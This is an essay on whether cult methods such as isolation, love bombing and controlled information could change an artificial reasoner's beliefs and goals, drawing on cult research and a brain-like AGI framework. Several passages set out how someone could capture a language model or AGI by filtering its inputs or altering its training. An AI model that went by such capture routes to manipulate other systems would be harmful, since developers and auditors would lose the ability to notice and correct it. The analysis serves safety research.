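# Limits of the cult analogy for artificial reasoners

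## What cults do and which AI systems are being compared

A high-demand group, or cult, asks its members for extensive obedience and commitment and makes it hard to leave. People who join may come to hold beliefs they would once have laughed at and to want things they never wanted before. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, ask whether an artificial reasoner's beliefs and goals could change in the same way.

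We can learn very little about AI systems from the cult analogy alone. A human recruit gets tired, misses people, wants to be liked and has a limited number of news sources. An AI system may share one of these weaknesses and lack the rest, or it may have a weakness that no recruit has. The comparison therefore has to examine each cult practice separately, and it requires a reasonably exact account of what cults do and how the AI systems in question learn and choose.

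Scholars disagree about the word "cult". The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, in a preface to his *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, grants that it is somewhat pejorative and that some observers prefer "new religions". He reserves it for groups with three features: a charismatic leader who increasingly becomes the object of worship, a tendency toward manipulation from above, and "thought reform", a systematic effort to remake people's beliefs and sense of who they are. What these groups attempt is less in doubt than how well it works. CREST's *Twist how beliefs may come and go*, from a British research centre on security threats, describes "brainwashing" as a widely discredited term.

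### From first contact to a costly exit

In February 1974, three women started talking to Steven Hassan, a 19-year-old student at Queens College in New York whose former girlfriend had just rejected him. In his doctoral dissertation, *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control*, Hassan (2020) recalls that they flirted, asked many personal questions and hid that they belonged to a religious group, the Unification Church of Sun Myung Moon. The timing fits the account in *The Psychology of Cults*, by the University of Texas Permian Basin (UTPB), that cults may look for people who are grieving, isolated or going through a major change in their lives.

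Members then shower the newcomer with affection and praise, a tactic known as "love bombing". UTPB explains that the group has no hold on the recruit at this stage, so the recruit must feel secure enough to come back. *Undoing Undue Influence and the BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (2024), from Hassan's organisation Freedom of Mind, also puts love bombing at the start, together with large promises such as eternal life or elite status in a better future society.

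Groups then isolate their recruits. Hassan's recruiters brought him to an estate in upstate New York, where he got little sleep and went through a programme of lectures and group pressure. Other groups isolate members by having them cut ties with outsiders. *ICSA Today*, a magazine on cultic groups, quotes a former member named Burchard, who had a lonely childhood and found a family in the group. The leader taught that people outside, in the "Crazy World", would hold members back, and that members should visit them only to break off contact. Burchard and Burchard's mother dropped the few friends and relatives they had.

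Within two weeks Hassan believed that Moon was the Messiah, alive on earth. The doctrine also held that Hassan's parents were merely his "physical" parents, and products of Satan. Such a belief helps the group because it discredits in advance the people most likely to object.

The demands then grow in small steps, according to Freedom of Mind. They can reach a level that few people would accept at a first meeting. Hassan left college, gave the group the money in his bank account, began to recruit others and ended up working 18 to 21 hours a day without pay.

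By this point leaving is hard. The Open University's *How to get someone out of a cult* points to sunk costs, because a member who has spent a lifetime's savings on "training" and broken with their family would have to accept those losses. Many groups also threaten those who leave with damnation, illness or insanity, and tell the remaining members to shun them.

Hassan got out after he fell asleep at the wheel of a fundraising van, hit a truck at 80 miles an hour and needed surgery and weeks of recovery. The group gave him permission to visit his sister. At her house his father begged him to listen to several former members, and on the fifth day Hassan concluded that Moon was a liar. By then he had rested, spent time away from the group and heard evidence from people who had once shared his beliefs. His story cannot show which of these changed his mind, and it comes from a man who has campaigned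 against such groups ever since, but the sequence of events matches the other accounts well.

### Lifton's criteria and Hassan's regrouping

During those five days, Hassan learned about a list that Lifton had drawn up from interviews with people who had gone through Chinese Communist thought reform in the 1950s. In the chapter "Ideological Totalism", Lifton (1961) names eight features of an environment built to change people and argues that each draws on particular emotional tendencies in the individual. Hassan later sorted much the same material into control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion (BITE). The two schemes correspond roughly as follows.

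| Lifton's criterion | What the group does | What it works on in the person | Nearest BITE heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milieu control | Controls what members see, hear, read and tell one another | Reliance on outside information | Information, behaviour |
| Mystical manipulation | Stages events so that they seem spontaneous or providential | Trust | Information |
| Demand for purity | Demands a moral perfection that nobody can reach | Guilt and shame | Thought, emotion |
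| Cult of confession | Makes members disclose faults, real or invented | Guilt, and a wish for relief and closeness | Information, emotion |
| Sacred science | Presents its doctrine as both holy and scientifically exact | A wish for certainty | Thought |
| Loading the language | Replaces argument with set phrases that end it | The need for words to think with | Thought |
| Doctrine over person | Ranks the doctrine above members' own experience and memory | The sense of one's own sincerity | Thought |
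| Dispensing of existence | Decides who has a right to exist and who has none | Fear of annihilation | Thought, emotion |

Most entries in the third column are emotions, and an AI system may have no counterpart to them. But milieu control and loaded language require a target that takes in outside information and reasons in words, which many AI systems do.

Hassan says that Lifton wanted to see all eight criteria before speaking of thought reform. Lifton is less strict in the chapter itself, where he writes that the more clearly an environment shows the eight themes, the closer the resemblance. He adds that no environment ever achieves complete totalism, that many fairly moderate ones show some signs of it, and that facile comparisons can mislead. His warning was about comparisons with other human institutions, and it applies with more force to software.

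BITE mainly adds control of the body to Lifton's account. Its list for behaviour control has about two dozen items, including control of sleep, diet, sex, clothing and money, required permission for major decisions, and, at the extreme, beating, imprisonment and murder. Hassan took the division into behaviour, thought and emotion from Leon Festinger, who developed the theory of cognitive dissonance (the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict), and added information as a fourth component. He credits the substance of the model to Lifton and others who studied Communist indoctrination. One critic, Birmingham, accuses him of rebranding other people's work, tracing the thought heading to Lifton and the information and emotion headings to books by Conway and Siegelman. This dispute over credit does not affect the list's usefulness.

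Hassan put his items to 1,044 participants and ran a principal component analysis, which looks for a small number of dimensions behind many answers. He found one strong dimension, which he named authoritarian control. Psychiatric Times' *Putting the New Framework into Practice* (2022) likewise reports that the four components reduce to nearly one factor. The four headings are therefore better read as a convenient way to sort practices than as separate mechanisms. The result also points to a general difficulty with human evidence. If groups that isolate their members also tend to exhaust and frighten them, real cases will seldom show which practice was responsible for the effects.

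Hassan's dissertation also describes two rival models that are relevant to machines. Edgar Schein, an army psychologist who studied Chinese methods at the same time as Lifton, described three stages: "unfreezing" a person through disorientation and loss of sleep or privacy, "changing" the person through indoctrination, reward and punishment, and "refreezing" the new identity with new clothes, a new name and new role models. The psychologist Margaret Singer listed six conditions, the last being that recruits do not know anyone plans to change them. She held that thought reform cannot succeed on someone who is functioning at full capacity and has given informed consent. Hassan thinks this is too optimistic, because it assumes that people can recognise covert techniques when they meet them. The same disagreement arises over whether an AI system that has read all the literature on cults would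 recognise such techniques when they were used on it.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has given the most developed account of an artificial reasoner modeled on humans. He writes about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical form of artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) that would get its abilities from learning and decision algorithms similar to those of the human brain.

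Byrnes (2026), in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems*, divides the brain into two subsystems. One, the Learning Subsystem, makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Byrnes says it "learns from scratch", which he explains in the preceding post, *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, as meaning that its output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only through experience, much as a neural network starts with random settings and improves with training. The cortex's learning rules and large-scale wiring are innate, however, so it is not a blank slate even at birth.

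The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, works from birth. Some of its circuits trigger behaviour directly. For example, a mouse runs when a dark shape expands overhead. Other circuits send the learning part of the brain signals that score what happens as good or bad. These signals make up the reward function, which is built in rather than learned. In people, it consists of innate drives such as hunger, pain and social drives. Byrnes gives the example of a squirrel, whose cortex runs a learning algorithm vaguely similar to a human's. The squirrel learns to bury nuts and the human learns to seek status, largely because their Steering Subsystems reward different things.

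Nothing in the steering part contains a concept such as "debt" or "Messiah". Such concepts are learned, and they can influence behaviour only if they acquire a learned value, which is how good or bad the learner has come to find a thing, an idea or a plan. Byrnes's sixth post, *Big picture of motivation*, describes the process. The learning part produces a thought, such as a plan to go to the café. A large set of predictors, trained by earlier experience, estimates how the steering part will react, including whether its overall evaluation will be good or bad. The steering part may accept the estimate or override it with its own information, such as pain. If the evaluation is good, the thought persists and can direct action. If it is bad, another thought replaces it. The predictors are then corrected based on what happens next.

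The simplest textbook version of that correction fits on one line:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the value learned so far, r is the reward just received, and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Suppose a lonely student attends a group's dinners, each of which yields a reward of 1, and α is 0.1. The value of the thought of the dinner starts at 0 and rises to 0.1 after one evening and about 0.65 after ten, by which time the idea of going is itself attractive. In a fuller version, called temporal difference learning, r also includes the value already learned for whatever comes next, so value spreads backwards from the dinner to the invitation and to the person who brings it. Byrnes thinks the brain uses a related method that differs from the textbook version in many ways. The numbers here are only an illustration, but they show how a group could change what somebody wants without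 changing any innate drive.

Byrnes presents this picture as his current belief and says neuroscientists have no consensus on it. A sympathetic essay in the magazine *Asterisk* calls the theory far from validated in its details, but notes an encouraging 2023 study. The study found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where a complicated set of built-in drives would require them. Byrnes acknowledges in his announcement of the revised series, *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, that evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. This disagreement affects the comparison with cults. If Byrnes is right, engineers can copy the learning part of the brain and leave out the social drives. But if the cortex has evolved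 social machinery of its own, a brain-like AGI might inherit some human susceptibilities without anyone intending it.

### Three systems

Byrnes argues that social drives are unnecessary for intelligence. His main evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, who understand the world and carry out elaborate plans although their social instincts differ greatly from other people's. A brain-like AGI would probably need an innate drive for curiosity, at least early in training, and perhaps one to attend to human language. Beyond those drives, its programmers can reward whatever they like. His twelfth post, *Two paths forward*, describes two ways of using that freedom.

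A *social-instinct AGI* has social drives modelled on human ones. Its builders would first work out how the hypothalamus and brainstem produce drives such as compassion, guilt and pleasure in others' approval (Byrnes's "approval reward"). They would then edit the set, presumably to remove drives like spite and lust for power, and install the result. They would not know exactly what the system would want, and their confidence in it would rest on the drives that shaped its wants.

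A *controlled AGI* has a reward function that serves its makers' specific goal, such as inventing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects, and includes no human-like social drives. The word "controlled" describes an aim, since Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would reliably keep such a system under control. He also expects real projects to mix the two approaches, for example by adding social instincts to a controlled AGI as a safeguard. The pure cases are more useful here because only one of them has the social drives that many cult practices exploit.

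The *language model* is the only one of the three that exists. Developers first train it to predict text, mostly written by humans, and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. Byrnes attributes its abilities overwhelmingly to imitation and warns against extrapolating from language models to agents that learn from reward, or vice versa. The contrast is not absolute, because the later training also uses rewards. But a language model normally stops learning when its training ends, as *Asterisk* points out, whereas a brain-like AGI would keep learning for as long as it ran. "Capturing" a language model can therefore mean either adding material to a conversation that sways its answers until the material is gone, or interfering with its training and altering the model itself.

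### The transfer test

Evidence about human recruits does not simply carry over to the social-instinct AGI, Byrnes explains. Such a system is unlikely to grow up in a human body among human beings, its builders might understand only a fraction of the relevant circuitry, and it could have ten times as many virtual neurons as fit into a skull. An argument of the form "people do this, so the AGI will" would hold only if the AGI resembled people in every respect. Otherwise, predicting the behaviour requires knowing how particular drives and experiences combine to produce it.

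Lifton's theory also suggests that a practice should fail if the individual lacks the matching emotional tendency. In the fuller text of his chapter at Apologetics Index, a website on religious movements, he writes that the group's practice, its philosophy and the individual's emotional tendencies "require, rather than directly cause, each other".

This suggests asking three questions about every cult practice: what its target must have for it to work, whether the social-instinct AGI, the controlled AGI or the language model has it, and, where a system lacks it, whether something else could produce the same result. Without the last question, the test would understate the risk, because a practice can fail on a system that doesn't get lonely or tired while another method achieves the same result.

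When a group confiscates a recruit's telephone, the recruit can no longer look up critics or former members, friends and relatives can no longer ring, and it becomes harder to call for a lift home. The group may also get these effects without taking the telephone. Freedom of Mind's *BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* lists control through texts, calls and internet tracking, and Hassan observes that cults now rarely keep people physically isolated in compounds, as they did from the 1970s to the 1990s. A telephone full of the group's own messages can isolate its owner fairly well. The effects matter more than the telephone itself, and each effect depends on a different feature of the target.

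Cutting off outside evidence can work on any learner whose conclusions depend on the information it receives, and that includes all three systems. An operator who switches off a language model's web search and chooses the documents it reads does much the same as a group that takes away a recruit's telephone, but without having to take anything from anyone. The model keeps what it learned in training, just as the recruit keeps old memories. Either kind of brain-like AGI would become more vulnerable over time, because the filtered evidence would keep shaping what it learned.

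Cutting cult members off from their friends works because people have a social drive. A social-instinct AGI may well have this drive too, depending on which human drives its builders copied and how strongly. A controlled AGI has no social drive, so losing contact with acquaintances would not reduce its reward. A language model may write as if it misses company because it learned from people who did, but that is poor evidence that it has a drive for company. Control over something an AGI needs for its task could give others similar leverage, even without a social drive. For example, if a controlled AGI needs measurements from outside laboratories to design its solar cell, whoever controls the connection to those laboratories can set conditions that the AGI has reason to meet.

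Cults block members from returning home, but an AI system that runs on its owner's computers usually has no home to return to, so this part of the practice has little effect on it. The system's connection may still carry useful reports to outside developers or auditors, who could notice that somebody has misled the system and correct it.

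## How well cult methods work on people

Recruitment figures suggest that cults are not very good at changing people, although the comparison between cults and AI systems is persuasive largely because of the belief that cults are. The best-known figures come from *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), a study of the Unification Church, the movement that recruited Hassan, by Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics.

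### From a weekend workshop to full-time membership

In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that a member of the movement asked whether she would like to study it. She needed about two years to get the terms she wanted, including independent funding and a complete list of British members from which to draw a random sample. She gave questionnaires to members and control groups, held interviews that usually lasted eight hours or more, and lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time.

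She also followed more than a thousand people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area during 1979. Ninety percent did not join, and most who did left voluntarily within two years. According to a review of the book in The Spectator (1984), 10 percent of the people who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week (another summary of the book says 8 percent), and 4 percent were full-time members two years later.

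Out of every 1,000 guests, about 100 joined, and about 40 of those stayed for two years. Critics of the brainwashing theory usually lead with the 10% of guests who joined, but the 40% of joiners who stayed is a better measure of the group's hold on its members.

Even the 0.1 probably overstates the recruiters' success with the general public. The guests had already met a member and agreed to give up a weekend, which most people who pass a recruiter in the street will not do.

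The psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied 104 potential converts in the United States at around the same time. Barker describes his results as remarkably similar to hers, so the low rate was probably not peculiar to London. For *The "Moonies"* (1979), Galanter and his colleagues gave a 216-item questionnaire to a representative sample of 237 members. The members scored below people of the same age and sex on a scale of general well-being, but they reported that they had been more distressed before converting and that their emotional state had improved afterward.

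If that is right, the group offered relief to unhappy people, which is a fairly ordinary reason to join. But the members described their earlier distress from memory, after adopting a doctrine that gave them a reason to think badly of their old lives. Barker (1986) notes in *Religious Movements*, a review of the research, that people's accounts of their conversions become more selective over time.

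High turnover was common elsewhere too. Barker's review estimates that the Unification Church never had more than 10,000 full-time members in the West at once, although 30,000 or more may have passed through during the 1970s. Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* reports that more than 57,000 young people joined The Family, formerly the Children of God, over 25 years, but that it had only about 3,000 adult members at the end of that period. These figures do not show how long the others stayed. Newcombe's *Lessons from cults and sectarian groups* calls voluntary departure "frequent and normal" and adds that a steady membership total often conceals it.

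### The dispute over brainwashing

The word "brainwashing" entered English in the early 1950s. In *The process of brainwashing*, Singer traces it to *hse nao*, or "wash brain", a colloquial Chinese name for the Communist programme of ridding people of their old beliefs. In the 1970s, American parents, journalists and some clinicians began to apply it to new religions. According to Barker's review, psychologists and psychiatrists tended to support the idea, while most sociologists dismissed it.

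The fullest case that cult methods work came from an American Psychological Association (APA) task force chaired by Margaret Singer. In *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*, Singer, Goldstein and colleagues (1986) argue that people can make harmful decisions while believing that they have chosen freely. They define freedom as the number of options a person has and the right to use them. Deception and indirect pressure can reduce this freedom by removing options, by making people misjudge what an option requires or leads to, or by hiding options that still exist. None of this requires physical confinement. For example, a recruit who does not know that a weekend of lectures belongs to a religious movement can refuse to join, but does not know there is a reason to.

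As evidence, the task force cites clinicians who had treated members and former members. Most of these patients had been under stress before they joined, for example after a romantic breakup, and most went through large and often sudden changes of personality. Patients are a poor guide to members in general, because people who did well in a group have little reason to see a clinician about it. The task force concedes that no reliable data exist for comparing the rate of harm in religious cults with the rate in mainstream society, that many members seem unharmed or even better off, and that the voluntary departure rate is probably much higher among all members than among those known to activists. It proposes an in-depth study of 10 to 15 randomly chosen groups, which would have dealt with the sampling problem.

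James Richardson, a sociologist at the University of Nevada, raises several objections, one of which concerns the theory's foundations. Lifton studied 40 people and described only 11 of them in detail, and Schein's original work was based on 15 American civilians who had come home from Chinese prisons. Both men found that the methods mostly produced outward compliance, often for a short time, even though the captors could use physical force. It would be surprising if cults achieved more with lectures and affection.

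Richardson also objects, following Dick Anthony and Thomas Robbins, that later theorists changed the claim. Lifton and Schein were "soft" determinists, who thought that pressure influences people but leaves them some say in the outcome. Anthony and Robbins call Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe "hard" determinists, who treat the recruit as almost a robot. Richardson also points to research on "seekers", who try out new religions because they want to change themselves. Richardson (1993), in *A Social Psychological Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About Recruitment to New Religions*, adds that if the techniques were as powerful as the theorists claim, they would keep members as well as recruit them, but they do not keep them.

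These arguments are strong against hard determinism, because a technique that fails nine times out of ten is not irresistible. They are weaker against the task force's text, which places brainwashing at one end of a continuum of influence and gives the convert's personality and actions a significant role. The two sides are therefore closer on this point than their language suggests. The anthropologist Galanti (1984), in *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, reached a similar middle position after attending a three-day workshop in California under an assumed identity. She expected brainwashing and did not find it, but she was struck by how far the members' subtle methods of socialisation had influenced her.

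### What the APA decided about the DIMPAC report

People on both sides still cite the APA's response to the task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control (DIMPAC). In *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*, Thomas (1986) told the task force that the responsible board's first reactions ranged from positive to mixed, and that for the most part its members thought the report was good.

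In February 1987 the American Psychological Association (APA) signed a brief in two former members' California lawsuit against the Unification Church. The APA argued that the scientific community did not accept the theory of coercive persuasion the plaintiffs relied on, or the methods of Singer, one of their experts. It moved to withdraw from the case on 27 March, according to *Documents on Brainwashing Controversies and the APA*, a collection by CESNUR, a research centre that opposes brainwashing theories.

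The board then rejected the report on 11 May. The American Psychological Association (1987) told the task force that the report "lacks the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" needed for its approval. One outside reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa, wrote that "brainwashing" was not a recognised theoretical concept and explained nothing. He thought psychologists knew little about techniques of persuasion and control, honest or deceptive, and should admit it. The other reviewer, Jeffrey Fisher of the University of Connecticut, objected that the report relied on anecdotes and flawed studies and drew conclusions that its evidence did not support. But he also thought the task force had an extremely difficult job because no good data existed.

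In a less quoted sentence of the memorandum, the board wrote that after much consideration it did not believe it had enough information to take a position on the issue. An article on CESNUR's website nevertheless presented the memorandum as a finding that theories of mental manipulation in new religions lack scientific rigour, a reading that *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* disputes. The text supports the narrower reading that the board rejected a report and left the theory undecided. The episode is therefore evidence that the case for brainwashing was weak in 1987, not that anyone had refuted the theory.

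### The people who stay

A group can recruit very few people and still have a strong influence on those few. Michael Langone, a psychologist on the task force, and others who share his view argue this from Barker's own figures. They compare her 4 percent with the roughly 1 percent of people at Billy Graham's Christian rallies who came forward at the end. Those people then went home to their families and jobs, while members of the Unification Church became full-time missionaries. The comparison is loose, since a rally audience has not agreed to spend a weekend with recruiters, but the size of the change matters. A 4 percent success rate would be weak for a method that persuades people to change their brand of coffee, but it needs explaining when they give up their careers and let a stranger choose whom they marry.

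The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki shifted the question from why people join to why they feel trapped in a group that is nominally voluntary. His *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) treats brainwashing as one of several things that can make it hard to leave. His colleague Stephen Kent calls brainwashing a technique for retaining members rather than for obtaining them. On this view, Barker's 90 percent is irrelevant, because the people who left after a weekend had never undergone the process.

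Anthony answers that if groups that demand total commitment trap people, they should lose fewer members than other groups, and some of their members should want to leave but be unable to. He says Zablocki acknowledges having no evidence of lower turnover. Zablocki (2005) replies by dividing Anthony's critique into 98 propositions, and maintains that none of them is at once correct, relevant and in conflict with his theory.

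Anthony's test is reasonable, but total turnover is too crude a measure for it. It combines people who leave after two weeks with people who leave after giving the group a house, and a group could lose nearly all its newcomers while keeping strong control over its long-term members. The second half of the test, which asks whether members want to leave and cannot, is better. Long membership alone proves little, since the people who stay may simply be those the group suits.

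Some groups do keep members for a long time. Singer and colleagues describe five small groups that formed around teachers of psychotherapy, whose members had often belonged for 10 to 15 years. They also describe the Center for Feeling Therapy in Los Angeles, which lasted about ten years and had 350 patients living near one another. The State of California alleged that the center's therapists had some patients beaten when they said they wanted to leave. If so, the beatings would explain why patients stayed, so their staying isn't evidence that the center changed their beliefs.

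In the most notorious case, more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died in November 1978 at Jonestown, a settlement in Guyana, most of them by drinking or being given cyanide. According to Barker's review, nearly 300 were under 17, and several people died of gunshot wounds as they tried to escape. Here too, nobody knows how many of the adults were willing. Even so, Jonestown shows that an average success rate is a very poor guide to the worst outcome.

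### Why members leave

Many people leave cults without a dramatic rescue. The usual picture that only a rescue can free them comes largely from how researchers found their subjects. Flo Conway, Jim Siegelman and a colleague surveyed 426 former members, 44 percent of them from the Unification Church, and found that 70 percent had gone through "deprogramming", in which outsiders, sometimes after a kidnapping, press a member to renounce the group. Langone surveyed 301 former members of 101 groups. Only 13 percent had gone through deprogramming, while 60 percent had left without any intervention and the groups had expelled another 9 percent. His respondents had also stayed longer, 6.7 years on average compared with 2.7 in the Conway survey. Hassan's exit, with his family and several former members around him, was therefore not typical.

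Deprogrammed members also condemn their groups more harshly than those who left on their own. Richardson thinks this is because they learn the brainwashing theory from their deprogrammers. Singer and colleagues think it more likely that the families who sought help were those whom the group had hurt most. Both could be true, and surveys taken after people leave cannot separate the two explanations. Barker found that deprogramming could backfire, with kidnapped members frequently returning to the movement more fanatical than before.

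Many of the reasons for leaving are ordinary. In her 1986 review, Barker describes people who had joined in the early 1970s and were approaching their late thirties, with partners and children. They had once been happy to make sacrifices and live thousands of miles from home, but were now less willing to go on missions that kept them from their families, and some wanted a settled career. Members who had once submitted to the leader's will might later resist demands for unquestioning obedience. By the mid-1980s, several Unification Church members were circulating critical underground newsletters, and discontent had reached the second level of the church's leadership.

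The Unification Church was especially likely to disappoint converts in this way. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, explains that it offered converts something they felt, or could easily be led to feel, was missing from their lives, and that for many this included its religious teaching. The Church taught that a close, God-centred family was the basic unit of the kingdom of heaven on earth. But members had to part from their parents, spouses and even children in pursuit of that kingdom, so someone who had joined because they wanted a family could leave for the same reason.

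Growing up inside the movement did not remove such wants either. Barker later found that a large majority of the first cohort of members' children had left.

People can leave a group and still hold its beliefs. For *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts* (1983), Galanter studied 66 former members, most of whom were still notably loyal to the movement and its beliefs. Turnover figures therefore understate how far a group has changed what people think. Twenty-three of the 66 reported serious emotional problems after leaving, but on average 3.8 years later the former members seemed to have settled down. Ash's *Cult-Induced Psychopathology* (1985) treats the 3.8 years as how long the problems lasted, which is not what Galanter's abstract says. Ash also notes that 71 percent of these former members had clearly left voluntarily, so forcible removal cannot account for all of the distress.

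*Being in-between* (2023), a study of former members in Sweden, finds that their groups had been highly controlling and abusive but had also given them love, belonging and a sense of meaning. People who left lost friends and sometimes relatives, and had to build a new view of the world. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* (2026) summarises research in which members seem well adjusted while in the group, but many report anxiety, depression or post-traumatic symptoms after leaving. That weakens the older finding that membership improves people's mental health, because current members may feel pressure to look happy when they answer questionnaires. However, the research deals largely with people who regard themselves as harmed, so it cannot supply the rate of harm that the task force lacked in 1986.

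The needs that lead people to join a group can also lead them to leave. A lonely person joins for company, stays while the group provides it, and may leave when a partner or child offers more. To keep its members, a group has to keep meeting their needs or make leaving so hard that they stay despite their disappointment. Most groups do neither very well, which explains much of their turnover.

A recruiter would have fewer ways to influence an artificial reasoner without these needs, but the reasoner would also lack most of a recruit's reasons to leave. Suppose somebody changed the goals of a controlled AGI through years of filtered evidence. It would not tire of the leader, miss its family or want a career of its own. Unless contrary evidence reached it or its developers stepped in, its reward function would not necessarily lead it back to its earlier goals. Barker's 4 percent therefore doesn't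 estimate how often such a system would stay captured, because the other 96 percent were people who wanted to be somewhere else.

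## Belonging, love-bombing and fear of exclusion

Cults usually offer a newcomer affection before they offer much doctrine, and the fear of losing that affection later helps keep members in. At first the group gives its warmth freely. Then it begins to make that warmth depend on conduct, praising members who bring a friend or give up a weekend and turning cool towards those who ask awkward questions. Finally it threatens to withdraw its affection altogether, often just by letting members see how it treats people who have left.

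The learning rule V ← V + α(r − V) helps to explain why the order matters. After ten friendly dinners, the student values the next one at about 0.65. If nobody speaks to the student at the eleventh, the reward r is 0 and the difference r − V is −0.65, a sharp disappointment. For a passer-by who has never met the group, V is 0, so the same silence changes nothing. On this rule alone, a group could punish people by ignoring them only after it had taught them to expect attention.

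Byrnes's account also suggests why groups stop giving affection unconditionally. He thinks approval is more rewarding when a lot seems to depend on the person who gives it. If a friend would admire us whatever we did, we start to take them for granted and try to impress somebody else. A group that praised its members whatever they did would gradually lose its hold on them, and making the praise conditional makes it more rewarding again.

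### A need for a few lasting bonds

All of this assumes that people want company badly enough to make sacrifices for it. Baumeister and Leary (1995) argue in *The Need to Belong* that this wish is a basic human motive comparable to hunger. They hypothesize that people need frequent, mostly pleasant contact with a few others, and need to believe that these others care about them and will continue to. Chatting with a changing series of strangers doesn't satisfy the need, and neither does a loving relationship with someone they never see. A residential group can supply both the contact and the belief, since recruits spend every day with the same people, who say the bond will last forever. Leary and Gabriel (2022), in *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging*, credit the 1995 article with drawing wider interest to the subject.

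Baumeister and Leary set nine criteria for a fundamental motive. Among other things, it should operate in almost any circumstances, steer thought and emotion, exist in all people, not derive from another motive, and make people ill or maladjusted if it goes unmet. They then reviewed existing research for evidence on each criterion.

The evidence that bonds form easily is strong, because much of it comes from experiments. In the Robbers Cave study, researchers assigned boys who had never met to groups at random, and the boys soon became fiercely loyal to their groups. Henri Tajfel and his colleagues planned to start with a grouping too trivial to produce favouritism and add features until it appeared, but participants favoured their own group from the start. Other researchers found favouritism even when a lottery had decided the groups. If a lottery can produce some loyalty, a week of shared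 meals and singing should produce it easily.

The hypothesis also predicts that people who already have enough close relationships should be less interested in new ones, which would explain why recruiters do better with someone who has just moved to a new city or lost a partner. It further predicts that relationships should partly replace one another. Baumeister and Leary imagine a young man without family or close ties who is content because he is deeply involved in a radical political movement.

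Baumeister and Leary also predict that people will resist breaking bonds, but the evidence for this is weaker because nobody can ethically run experiments on ending important relationships. Members of temporary training groups promise one another reunions, most of which never take place. Many women stay with partners who beat them. The need to belong could explain why they stay, but so could money, children or fear of what the partner would do, and Baumeister and Leary present it as only one of several possible explanations. A cult member's loyalty is hard to explain for the same reason, since the need to belong is only one possible cause.

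### Being left out of a ball game

Exclusion can hurt even when it has almost no practical consequences. In *Ostracism*, the psychologist Kipling Williams (2007) describes being ignored or rejected as a signal of threat that people detect by reflex. Much of the evidence comes from Cyberball, a computer game that he and his colleagues introduced in 2000. Participants believe they are tossing a ball on screen with two or more other people, but a program controls the other players. In one condition the participant gets a fair share of the throws, while in the other they get the ball twice at the start and never again. Afterwards the experimenters usually ask about four needs: belonging, self-esteem, control and a sense of meaningful existence.

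*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) combined 120 studies of Cyberball, a virtual ball-tossing game in which some participants are excluded, with 11,869 participants in total. On the first measure after the game, excluded players scored on average 1.36 standard deviations worse than included players. If scores follow a bell curve, the average excluded player was worse off than about 91 percent of the included ones. On the last measure in each study, which the researchers estimate came about five minutes after the game, the gap was still around 0.73 standard deviations. The effect held across countries, ages and sexes.

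In *Facial Temperature Responses to Ostracism in Women* (2025), 95 women played both versions of the game. They rated the satisfaction of their needs at 5.34 on average when the other players included them and at 1.86 when the other players left them out.

The players had no history with the people who ignored them and nothing to gain from catching a ball. Their distress therefore can't come mainly from affection that the group gave and then withdrew, as the learning rule alone would require. It seems instead to come from the reward function itself, which would include an innate drive that scores exclusion as bad. Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) found similar distress even in players who knew that a computer controlled the other two, so knowing that an exclusion is meaningless does not prevent it from hurting.

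Williams expected the immediate pain to be much the same in all circumstances. The combined data do not support this very well. Effects varied so widely that, by the researchers' estimate of the spread, a new study could plausibly find anything from −3.2 standard deviations to +0.5. In the 52 experiments that also varied something else, such as who the other players were, the second factor changed, on average, how much exclusion hurt at first. In *Cyberbomb*, Van Beest, Williams and Van Dijk replaced the ball with a bomb, and exclusion then caused less immediate distress. Being left out seems to bother people less when joining in looks dangerous. A cult that wants its members to fear exclusion therefore has good reason to describe the outside world, rather than the group, as dangerous.

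How people act after being excluded matters more to a group than how they feel. Excluding a doubter may make that person more obedient or more hostile. JoVE's *Ostracism*, a teaching account of the original experiment, describes a conformity test that followed a game of Cyberball. Excluded players conformed more, which the experimenters interpreted as an attempt to restore their sense of belonging. In other Cyberball studies, excluded players were more aggressive, giving someone louder blasts of noise or more hot sauce.

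These experiments also last only minutes, whereas shunning can last for the rest of a person's life. Williams's theory includes a stage of resignation, in which people who have been ignored for months or years become helpless and depressed, but producing that in a laboratory would be unethical. Cyberball shows that the drive exists and that even slight exclusion triggers it, but it cannot show how much a member would sacrifice to avoid losing everyone they know.

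### Comfort and fear from the same person

A group that turns cruel may draw its members closer, which would not happen if people only disliked pain and liked kindness. Alexandra Stein, a social psychologist who once belonged to a political cult, offers an explanation in *Terror, Love and Brainwashing* (2017). She builds on attachment theory, John Bowlby's account of the tie between children and their caregivers. A frightened child runs to its parent, calms down and goes back to exploring. If the parent is also what frightens it, the child has nowhere to run. It approaches and shrinks back at the same time, a pattern developmental psychologists call disorganised attachment.

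Stein argues that a cult puts adults in the same position. It first removes their other sources of comfort by cutting them off from family and friends, and even from confiding privately in one another. It then keeps them afraid through predictions of disaster, public criticism or the leader's rages. The leader and the group are by now their only refuge, so members respond to the fear by moving closer to the people who cause it. They also find it hard to think clearly about the relationship, because that would mean recognising their only protector as a danger. On this theory, a safe relationship with somebody outside the group helps most.

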